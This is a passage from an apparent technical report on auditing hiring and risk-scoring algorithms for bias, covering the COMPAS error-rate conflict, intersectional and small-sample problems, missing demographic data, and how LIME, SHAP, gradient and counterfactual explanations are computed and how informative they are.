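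Exact cancellation, as in the example with two jobs, probably explains little of the difference between the pooled and separate results. White applicants rarely faced adverse impact, so few positions could offset the ones that disadvantaged Black applicants. More likely, pooling hid the large gaps by averaging them with many small ones. Grouping positions by occupation had nearly the same effect as pooling everything. In computing and mathematical jobs, for example, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the limit, even though one in six of the positions tested had adverse impact after correction. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation with overall ratios below 0.8, for both Black and Asian applicants.

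New York City requires employers to have hiring algorithms audited for bias. The city's guidance lets a vendor give the auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge all the employers' data. An audit that follows the example could miss what Bommasani and colleagues found.

The study covers one vendor with an unusual method, so its results may not carry over to software that reads CVs. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, and they could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. They also didn't know how each employer used the recommendations. Adverse impact at 82 positions is therefore a reason to investigate those models, but it does not establish that 82 employers or models violated the law.

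Comparing racial groups can also miss people whom the software repeatedly rejects for reasons unrelated to race. On average, positions in the data rejected 41.8% of applicants. If each position rejected applicants independently at that rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all four, but 10% were. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess when they analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, which did not all rely on one vendor.

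This may be partly because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so similar models keep scoring the same performance. When pymetrics ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 models, even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52. But in a simulation where people applied more widely to related positions, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

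### COMPAS and the conflict between measures

Besides selection rates, groups can be compared by error rates, and the best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness arose because the two sides compared different error rates. COMPAS, a program then sold by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants.

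Their article opens with two arrests for petty theft. An 18-year-old Black woman who had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter scored 8, while a 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery scored 3. He later committed a serious theft, and she was not charged again. The journalists also compared scores with later arrests for thousands of defendants. The table gives the counts from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats any score above 4 as higher risk. "Positive" means a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive harms the defendant.

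| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate: rated higher risk among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate: rated low risk among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Positive predictive value: reoffended among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

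ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk rating, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to get a low rating. Northpointe replied by pointing to the last row. A higher-risk rating meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups, so a judge had no reason to interpret it differently for Black and white defendants.

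Both sides calculated correctly. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the two forms of equality conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value.

Out of every person in the group, a share p × (1 − FNR) reoffends and gets a higher-risk rating. These are the true positives. PPV is the proportion of true positives among all higher-risk ratings, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Multiplying the two gives the false positives as a share of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share that does not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

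FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups but p differs, FPR has to differ too. Take a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3:

- With a base rate of 0.5, 500 of 1,000 people reoffend and 350 of them get a higher-risk rating. Another 233 people get that rating wrongly, which is 47% of the 500 who do not reoffend.
- With a base rate of 0.4, 400 people reoffend and 280 of them get a higher-risk rating. Another 187 get it wrongly, which is 31% of the 600 who do not reoffend.

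A developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 31% while keeping its false negative rate at 30%, if they found a more accurate way to score that group. But the PPV would then be 69% in the first group and 60% in the second, so the same rating would mean different things for the two groups. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the program makes no false positives.

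The formula also indicates how much of the COMPAS gap comes from base rates. If the program had the same PPV and FNR for Black defendants as for white defendants, the difference in base rates alone would raise the false positive rate from 23% for white defendants to 38% for Black defendants. The actual rate for Black defendants was 45%, mainly because COMPAS missed fewer of those who reoffended. Chouldechova also found large gaps when only scores above 7 counted as high risk, as some critics preferred, so ProPublica's choice of threshold was not responsible for the imbalance.

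Chouldechova describes a similar result that Kleinberg and colleagues proved at about the same time. They showed that a calibrated score generally cannot have the same average across groups both among people who reoffend and among those who do not. This extends the conflict from a single threshold to the scores themselves.

The unequal false positive rates can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a longer sentence to everyone above the threshold. If the difference is ten months, ProPublica's figures imply that among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants serve 2.1 months more on average than white defendants. If a high score instead leads to help, such as drug treatment, the same gap means that Black defendants in this group benefit more on average. A reader therefore needs to know what happens to people after they are scored before deciding which error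 matters most.

The base rate may also be wrong. ProPublica counted people as reoffending if police arrested them again and booked them into jail, so heavier policing of one group would raise its apparent base rate. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the sample also contained too many people who reoffended. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the positive predictive values, Northpointe's preferred measure. It hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, the basis of ProPublica's main finding, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among people who did.

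Overall accuracy depends on base rates too. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, point out that a model that always answers "no cancer" is highly accurate in a group where cancer is rare. If 2% of one group and 10% of another have cancer, the model is 98% accurate in the first and 90% in the second, yet it misses every case in both.

### Combined groups

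The two jobs in the earlier example could also be two sexes. Suppose an employer recommends 70% of Black men, 50% of Black women, 50% of white men and 70% of white women, with equal numbers applying from each group. Its selection rate is 60% for Black people, white people, women and men. Separate audits by race and by sex would both report an impact ratio of 1.0, but Black women have a ratio of 0.71 compared with white women. Researchers call groups defined by more than one attribute intersectional.

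An audit limited to one attribute can miss a disparity in another. In ProPublica's data, 61.2% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of the women did. The rating therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's, which an audit by race alone would not show. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

The number of groups grows quickly when an audit checks every combination of characteristics. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 groups, so an audit of 1,000 applicants would have an average of 25 people in each, and far fewer in some.

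### Samples that are too small

Small groups cause errors in both directions. Suppose an employer selects 60% of applicants from each of two groups, and an auditor samples 30 people from each. Group B's selection rate in the sample has about a one in seven chance of being less than four-fifths of A's, and A's has the same chance of being less than four-fifths of B's. An auditor who used the four-fifths rule without a significance test would therefore report a nonexistent disparity more than a quarter of the time.

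The significance test prevents most of these false alarms, but it also misses real disparities. If the true selection rates are 60% and 48%, exactly at the four-fifths threshold, an audit with 30 people per group has only about a 15% chance of finding a significant difference. It needs about 270 people per group to raise that chance to 80%. Larger gaps are easier to detect, but with 30 people per group, even the difference between 50% and 70% in the two-job example is not significant (z = 1.6).

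A result of "no significant difference" from a small audit is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment. Reporting the range of impact ratios consistent with the data would be more informative. Auditors can also combine decisions from several years or several similar positions, but different patterns may then cancel out again.

Following EEOC guidance, Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. That left 772 of the 1,746 positions for the comparison involving Black applicants. More than half the positions had no result for Black applicants, which does not mean they had no adverse impact.

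### Missing demographic data

The pymetrics sample shrank mainly because people's race was often unknown. Only 40.2% of applicants had reported it, and some employers did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact because they could not count Black applicants whose race was unknown or test positions with too few applicants known to be Black. They very likely did undercount the people affected, but the impact ratios could be too high or too low, depending on who chose to report their race.

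For example, suppose a model recommends 600 of 1,000 people in group A and 450 of 1,000 in group B, a ratio of 0.75. Half of the people in A report their group, regardless of score. In B, people who are confident of doing well are more willing to report it, so 50% of those the model recommends do so, compared with 40% of the rest. The auditor therefore sees 225 recommendations among the 445 people who reported being in B, or 51%, compared with 60% in A. The ratio rises to 0.84, and the model passes.

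An auditor can try to fill the gaps by guessing people's race from their names and neighbourhoods. Bommasani and colleagues did not do this and had no names to work with. Guessing also tends to make disparities look smaller, because each guessed group contains some people from the other. If the true selection rates are again 60% and 45%, and a fifth of each guessed group belongs to the other, the auditor measures 57% and 48%, which again gives a ratio of 0.84. This calculation assumes that wrong guesses are unrelated to the model's decisions. If the model disadvantages people with distinctively Black names, and the auditor uses the same names to identify Black applicants, the measured gap could instead be too large.

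US authorities will soon have less demographic information about workplaces. Since 1966, the EEOC has required large employers to report the race and sex of their workers in broad job categories. In July 2026 it proposed ending the requirement, which currently covers companies with at least 100 employees (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). On 8 December it voted 2–1 to end it (NPR, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*).

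Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, argues that the reports are unnecessary and that some companies used such data to favour women and minorities unlawfully. Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against the change, says it will make discrimination harder to prove. The reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they could not be used to calculate a screening model's impact ratio, but they helped investigators decide which employers to examine. Lucas notes that the EEOC can still subpoena demographic data during an investigation, though it will have to decide whom to investigate without the reports.

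## How feature attributions and counterfactual explanations are computed

Most post-hoc explanation methods change the inputs on one person's application and record what happens to the score. They differ in which inputs they change, which values they substitute, and how they summarize the results in a few numbers or a sentence. These choices can change the reasons given in a refusal letter even when the model and the applicant stay the same.

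### LIME

LIME, which comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), approximates a complex model near one applicant with a simple linear formula. The calculation has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the application and change some of the items in each copy at random.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how similar it is to the real application.
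4. Pick a small number of inputs, K, and fit a linear formula that predicts the recorded scores from those inputs alone.

The explanation consists of the K coefficients in the formula. Fitting the formula means making this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here x is the real application, z is an altered copy and f(z) is the model's score for that copy. g(z′) is the linear formula's score, where z′ is a simplified version of the copy, such as a list of which items are unchanged. D measures the distance between z and x, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance.

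What the explanation contains can depend on σ, which the data do not determine. Suppose the lender's model deducts the same amount for every loan longer than 36 months, and an applicant asks for 48. With a small σ, only copies with periods close to 48 months carry much weight. The deduction is the same for all of them, so the repayment period gets a coefficient of about zero. With a large σ, copies with 24-month loans also carry weight, and the repayment period appears as a strong reason for refusal. Both formulas fit the model well within their own neighbourhoods.

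Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear formula if the model is highly non-linear even close to the applicant. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the copies and showing the result to the user. LIME can still expose flaws in how a model makes decisions. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted online posts about Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the program relied on words such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

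### SHAP

SHAP divides the difference between an applicant's score and the average score among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Imagine learning an applicant's details one at a time. Before learning anything, the best guess is the average score. Each new detail changes the expected score, until all the details are known and the expectation equals the actual score. The size of each change can depend on what came before, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

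φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, and n is the number of inputs. The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of that set. The term v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known, so the last bracket is the change in expected score from adding i. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

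In a linear model, the most common version of SHAP calculates an input's contribution as its weight times the difference between its value and the average. If the lender's model deducts 0.01 per month and the average loan runs for 18 months, a loan length of 48 months contributes −0.01 × (48 − 18), or −0.30.

A model with twenty inputs has 1,048,576 different sets of inputs, so programs usually take shortcuts. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to speed up the calculation. KernelSHAP, which works for any model, tries a random sample of sets and fits a weighted linear formula, much as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make this formula produce Shapley values.

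*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that KernelSHAP and LIME both sample at random, so running either again on the same application changes the attributions. Martens and colleagues give a credit example in which two runs of SHAP produce different sets of important inputs. Using more samples reduces this variation. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate.

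### Two ways to fill in a missing input

To calculate v(S), a program has to run the model with some inputs unknown, but most models cannot accept blanks. Interventional SHAP fills the blanks with values from other applicants, whatever the known inputs are. Conditional SHAP fills them with values that are typical of people who share the known inputs. In symbols, with X for a random applicant and R for the remaining inputs:

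- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

An example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum's *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), restated here in credit terms, shows the difference. Suppose a model receives two yes/no inputs, whether the applicant has a steady job and whether they live in a certain neighbourhood. The two answers always agree in the data, and each is "yes" half the time. The model ignores the neighbourhood and gives a score of 1 for a steady job and 0 otherwise, so the average score is 0.5. An applicant with two "yes" answers scores 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and this 0.5 is what has to be divided between the two inputs.

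| | Change if job comes first | Change if neighbourhood comes first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional: job | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interventional: neighbourhood | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional: job | +0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Conditional: neighbourhood | 0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |

Interventional and conditional SHAP differ when the neighbourhood is revealed before the job. Interventional SHAP draws the job answer from all applicants, half of whom have a steady job, so the expected score stays at 0.5. Conditional SHAP draws it only from applicants in the same neighbourhood, all of whom have a steady job, so the expected score rises to 1 before the job is known.

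Both sets of contributions add up to 0.5. Interventional SHAP shows how the score depends on what someone enters in each field, while conditional SHAP shows how much each fact about the applicant would help an outsider guess the score. The neighbourhood is useful for guessing, even though changing it on the form would not affect the score.

Janzing and colleagues argue that only the interventional version is right for explaining a model, because the conditional version can give weight to an input the model ignores. A refusal letter that listed such an input would not be faithful to the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by both versions, and replaced the highest-ranked inputs with average values one at a time. Predicted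 risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The test favours that version by design, since in a linear model it ranks inputs by how much replacing them with the average changes the score. However, the effect of changing an input is also roughly what a refused applicant wants to know.

Conditional SHAP did better when the goal was to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. In another test, they predicted deaths without using body mass index, but conditional SHAP still gave the index weight because it correlates with inputs such as waist size. They suggest this could help detect a model's indirect reliance on a protected attribute that its developers left out.

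In the example with two inputs, the interventional version runs the model on people who live in the neighbourhood but have no steady job, although the data contains no such people. Training does little to control a model's scores for combinations of inputs absent from the training data, so those scores may be arbitrary, but they still affect the explanation.

"SHAP" can refer to either the conditional or the interventional version. Lundberg and Lee defined the conditional version and filled in missing feature values independently of the known ones only as an approximation. But recent releases of widely used SHAP software use the interventional version by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

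### Whom the applicant is compared with

A lender can use SHAP to explain the gap between a refused applicant and people who were approved, instead of starting from the average of all applicants. US rules already accept more than one comparison group. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much this choice matters in simulated credit records. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen either at random or because the model's decision trees sorted them most like the applicant.

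Switching from one version to the other changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. The median rank correlation between the two sets of contributions was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. Because the data were simulated, Sudjianto and Burakov could also replace the model with the true risk formula, which changed the leading reason for only about 7% of applicants. The choice of comparison group therefore mattered much more than the model's errors.

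Their most extreme case was an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on an account and was using 53% of their revolving credit, such as credit cards. In the contributions below, positive numbers count against the applicant.

| | Random people who just passed | Similar people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Share with late payments | 54% | 100% |
| Average use of credit limit | 53% | 27% |
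| Contribution of late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |

The applicant stood out for late payments but not for credit use when compared with the random group, and more for credit use than for late payments when compared with the similar group. A letter could faithfully give either late payments or credit use as the main reason.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue for a comparison close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. Their argument counts against an illustration by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo that used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each input. But it doesn't settle the choice in Sudjianto and Burakov's experiment, where both groups were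 close to the threshold.

### Gradient methods

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast the model's score f changes when input xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay the same. The method computes this slope for each input of one application. It suits neural networks, whose scores usually change smoothly. A decision tree's score is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

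The gradient for an input can be zero even when that input had a large effect on the score. Suppose each extra 1,000 euros of income between 20,000 and 50,000 euros adds 0.01 to the score, and income above 50,000 makes no difference. For an applicant who earns 60,000, the gradient for income is zero, although income has raised their score by 0.30 compared with someone who earns 20,000.

Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the slopes along a straight line from a baseline application x′ to the real one:

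IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

The number α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real application. If the baseline income is 20,000 euros and the applicant's is 60,000, the slope of the score with respect to income is 0.01 per 1,000 euros for the first three-quarters of the way and zero for the rest. The average slope is 0.0075 per 1,000 euros, and multiplying it by the difference of 40 thousand euros gives income a contribution of 0.30. The contributions of all the inputs add up to the difference in score between the applicant and the baseline.

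If the baseline income were 55,000 euros, income would contribute nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists all zeros, the population average and random records from the training data among common baselines. A baseline of all zeros may be reasonable for an image, where it means a black picture, but in a loan application it describes someone aged zero with no income.

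### Counterfactual explanations

In its strict form, a counterfactual explanation names the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, whose theorems concern what explanations can rule out, define it like this:

find the v with the smallest size ‖v‖ for which c(x + v) ≠ c(x).

Here x is the application, v is the change to it and c is the decision, either approval or refusal. The program needs only the model and the application, and it returns an altered application that the lender would have approved. Günther and colleagues note that several changes can tie for smallest and that real programs often search by trial and error, so they may not find the smallest change.

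Suppose that an applicant scores 0.60 and needs 0.70. The model deducts 0.01 for each month of the loan and adds 0.02 for every 100 euros in the applicant's account and 0.05 for each year in the current job. It also adds 0.10 for an address in certain neighbourhoods, but not the applicant's. All of these statements are then true:

- "We would have approved a loan of 38 months instead of 48."
- "We would have approved you with 500 euros more in your account."
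- "We would have approved you with two more years in your job."
- "We would have approved you at an address in another neighbourhood."

The lender still has discretion when choosing the smallest change, because size depends on units. If the program measures the loan in months, the balance in euros and job tenure in years, the first three changes have sizes of 10, 500 and 2, so the job tenure change is smallest. If it measures tenure in months too, that change has a size of 24, and the shorter loan is the smallest change. Dividing each change by how much the item typically varies between applicants could make yet another change the smallest. There are also many combinations of changes, such as a loan five months shorter with 250 euros more in the account.

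Whoever chooses the counterfactual therefore influences how people understand the refusal. The counterfactual about the 38-month loan makes the refusal look like a result of what the applicant asked for. The one about the address suggests that the lender marks people down for where they live, which could lead to a discrimination complaint. A lender can avoid that complaint by mentioning only the repayment period, without writing anything false. The choice also matters to an applicant who wants to try again, since some changes are impossible and the same change may be harder for some groups than for others.

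### What a short list leaves out

A letter usually lists only the inputs with the largest contributions. Suppose seven inputs counted against an applicant, with contributions of −0.30, −0.10 and five of −0.08 each, for a total of −0.80. The top two account for −0.40, so a letter that lists only those two leaves out half of the total.

The five smaller inputs that make up the missing half may all describe the applicant's neighbourhood, such as local house prices and local default rates. Together they contribute −0.40, which is more than the repayment period, but the letter lists none of them. If the lender grouped them into one factor before ranking, the neighbourhood would come first. The way a lender divides information into inputs can therefore determine whether a proxy appears in the letter.

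Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, measured this loss in a model trained on public loan data. They explained its scores for 100 applicants and added up the absolute values of the contributions. The top four inputs accounted for 72.3% of the total on average. For the median applicant, it took six of the 17 inputs to reach 80%.

A list can also omit an important factor because another input already reflects it. In the same model, a record of past default ranked 16th of 17. The model relied instead on the loan grade, which reflects credit history. Pratama and Tseng point out that a notice based on these rankings would leave out past defaults even though they influenced the outcome through the grade. Such a notice could mislead the applicant about the decision even if it described the model accurately.

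Shanklin and colleagues describe a different problem that occurs when two factors matter only in combination. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a letter listing the top two reasons would include only late payments and enquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

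Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would get any weight even though together they caused the whole penalty.

Turning the list into prose can introduce further errors. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the top four contributions and told it to describe them without adding anything. In the letter they checked, the model wrote that the applicant's age, income and reason for borrowing increased the risk, although the attributions showed that all three reduced it. It also omitted the largest factor, a loan as big as the applicant's annual income. The instruction was not enough to prevent these errors, though one letter cannot show how often they occur.

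### How much the methods disagree

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Pratama and Tseng found a similar pattern in their credit model when they averaged contributions over applicants. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs but only one of their top three, and the input LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. Letters based on the two methods could therefore seem to describe different models if they listed only three reasons, though they would look much alike if they listed ten. Because these rankings are averages, the methods may agree more or less closely on single decisions.

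Attribution methods can also disagree about a protected attribute. In a credit case study in *XALIGN* (2026), TreeSHAP and LIME both gave age a positive contribution for the youngest applicants and a negative one for several older age bands. KernelSHAP agreed about the youngest applicants, but its contributions for most others were close to neutral. Someone checking how the model treats older people could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on the method.

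Some disagreement between explanations is sampling noise, which more computation can reduce. But *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods fill in missing inputs and divide effects that depend on several inputs together. More computation would not remove those differences, because the methods calculate different things.

Testing explanations against the model does not always show which one is best either. Shanklin and colleagues discuss two common tests of faithfulness. The sufficiency test checks whether the model's score stays the same with only the inputs in the explanation. The comprehensiveness test checks whether the score falls without those inputs. Suppose a model approves anyone with a steady job or large savings, and an applicant has both. The explanation "steady job" passes the sufficiency test because the job alone is enough for approval, but it fails the comprehensiveness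 test because the applicant would still be approved without the job. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the right test depends on what the explanation is for.

Even if everyone agreed on a method, the explanation would depend on which model the lender chose. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used 20 datasets to compare SHAP explanations from pairs of models that made the same prediction. In 76.8% of 93,510 comparisons, the models' top three inputs differed by at least one, and in 8.0% they had none in common. Sex can be among the top three for one model and not for the other, so an auditor who read only the explanations might flag one model and clear the other, although both made the same decision about the applicant. Unlike when two methods disagree, both explanations may be right, since two models can reach the same decision in different ways.

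## How much an explanation reveals about the model behind it

Two models can refuse the same applicant for different reasons, so an explanation is useful only if it helps to tell such models apart. Some researchers study this by changing the inputs or the model and observing what happens to the explanation. Others try to prove what a reader can conclude from an explanation, given what the reader already knows about the model.

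### Tests of faithfulness

The simplest test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the score moves. If the lender's letter gives a repayment period of 48 months as the reason for a low score, replacing it with a typical 18 months should raise the score. In a deletion test, the tester removes inputs one at a time, from most to least important, and rates an explanation higher if the score moves quickly. An insertion test starts with a blank application and adds the inputs in the same order.

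If replacing some of an applicant's inputs changes the score a lot, the score depends on those inputs, at least for the values the tester tried. A small change is harder to interpret, because the applicant's real values may have been close to the replacements. Replacing inputs can also create unrealistic combinations, as interventional SHAP does. If the tester sets income to zero for someone with a large mortgage, the score may drop sharply because the combination is unusual, even if income had little effect on the original decision.

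The choice of test can also determine which method ranks highest. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compares versions of SHAP that fill in missing inputs in different ways, and finds that none ranks first on every measure. Filling in zeros did best on the deletion test, but the resulting attributions did not match those from versions that use real data. Versions that concentrated attribution on a few inputs did better on the insertion test, but their attributions changed more when the input changed slightly. A lender that chose its method by one of these scores would be relying mostly on that test's assumptions.

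Another test is to replace the numbers the model learned in training with random ones and explain the decision again. If the explanation stays the same, it probably contains little about what the model learned. Günther and colleagues describe an extreme case, an "explanation" that always returns the applicant's largest input value, whatever the model does. But passing this test does not establish much, because an explanation can pass without telling the applicant anything new. They also describe an "explanation" that only repeats the score, which is perfectly faithful and would pass because it changes whenever the score does.

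Randomisation can also make a sound method look bad. Suppose an applicant's repayment period is five times as far from the average as any of their other inputs, after adjusting for units. In a linear model, SHAP multiplies this distance by the input's weight, so the repayment period will often rank first even when the weights are random. A tester who compared only the top reason would wrongly conclude that SHAP ignores the model.

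Testers can avoid some of these problems by adding an artificial signal to the training data, confirming that the model relies on it, and checking whether the explanation reveals it. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, measures of how strongly a model responds to a concept that a person chooses, and rankings of influential training examples. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know what signal to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions could also point to a planted signal that the model did not use.

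This is the most convincing of the tests because the tester knows the right answer. But a method that finds one strong planted signal may still miss a real one. A lender's model might infer an applicant's neighbourhood from several weakly related inputs, none of which stands out.

### What a reader can rule out

Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation adds anything to what the reader already knew from the decision. Their framework narrows down the possible models in steps:

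1. Start with every model the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees.
2. Keep the models that give this applicant the score they received.
3. Of those, keep the models for which the explanation would also be correct.

The test takes a random sample of other applicants and every combination of scores that the models left after step 2 could give them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that the models left after step 3 cannot produce all of these combinations. Ruling out a few models is not enough, because the reader learns nothing about the model's other decisions if the remaining models can still score other applicants in every way that was possible before.

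A model with one input is enough to see how this works. Suppose that the lender scores applicants only on years in their current job. Someone with 4 years scores 0.60, and the explanation is the gradient, 0.05 per year. If the reader knows that the model is a straight line, only one line fits:

score = 0.60 + 0.05 × (years − 4).

The reader can work out that someone with 6 years scores 0.70. But suppose they know only that the model is a straight line with ripples no higher than 0.001. Then this model also fits, with the angle in radians:

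score = 0.60 + 0.001 × sin(50 × (years − 4)).

The second model's slope at 4 years is also 0.05 (0.001 × 50), but every applicant scores between 0.599 and 0.601, so someone with 6 years gets about 0.60. The gradient is faithful to both models, but the applicant still cannot tell from it whether staying in the job would help.

How much a counterfactual reveals depends on background knowledge in the same way. Say the lender refuses a 48-month loan and tells the applicant that it would have approved 38 months. If the reader knows that the model has a single cut-off for loan length, they can infer that it approves every loan of 38 months or less and refuses every loan of 48 months or more. But a model with many cut-offs could approve 38 months and refuse both 37 and 39. The reader learns more if 38 months is guaranteed to be the closest approved length, because the model must then refuse everything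 from 39 to 57 months. Programs that search by trial and error cannot give this guarantee.

Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for four types of explanation. One type, the anchor, consists of a rule, such as "loan over 36 months and under two years in the job", and the rule's precision, which is the share of people covered by the rule who get the same decision as the applicant.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
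|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function, even one with a limit on its slope | the slope is limited and cannot change abruptly |
| Interventional SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor | a decision tree of any depth, if the precision is below 100% | the tree has a known maximum depth, or the precision is 100% |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | a tree of any depth or any continuous function | the tree has a known maximum depth, or the score has a known maximum steepness and the lender also reports the counterfactual's score |
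| Closest counterfactual | – | the model is any tree or continuous function |

The SHAP result is the most surprising, because SHAP uses scores from across the whole range of inputs. But an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of real or artificial people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. If the inputs are continuous, a random sample will almost never include such a person. A deep enough tree can therefore give everyone in the sample any score without changing the applicant's explanation.

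Shallow trees do not have this freedom. A tree that applies at most three tests to each applicant can give at most eight different scores. Once the sample includes all eight, there is no room left to adjust the explanation separately. But lenders often use sums of many trees. One hundred trees with six tests each are equivalent to a single tree with up to 600. If the reader knows only that maximum, SHAP is still informative according to the theorem, but the proof relies on samples of around 2⁶⁰⁰ people, so the guarantee would be of no practical use to an applicant.

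### How much weight the negative results can bear

The framework counts only what a reader can rule out with certainty. By that standard, if the model could be any function, a million observed decisions would also reveal nothing about the next one. Günther and colleagues show that the negative results, with a minor restriction for anchors, still hold when the reader sees any finite number of explanations. They leave open whether many explanations could make some models very unlikely without excluding them. Explanations of complex models therefore come with no guarantee, but they may still be useful as evidence.

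The positive results are also weaker than they sound. An explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model's behaviour only in a tiny region around the applicant, and it can rule out some models while still encouraging a false conclusion about the real one. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples of models whose scores cannot change abruptly but whose exact SHAP values still mislead people.

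The definition also doesn't count information about which inputs a model uses, even though that matters for fairness. In the earlier example with two inputs, everyone with a steady job lived in a certain neighbourhood, and nobody else did. A model that uses only the job would therefore give each real applicant the same score as a model that uses only the neighbourhood. Interventional SHAP would give all the credit to the job for the first model and to the neighbourhood for the second. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative in a setting like this, because the explanation does not narrow down the decisions about real people. But a regulator might care a great deal about which of the two inputs the lender uses.

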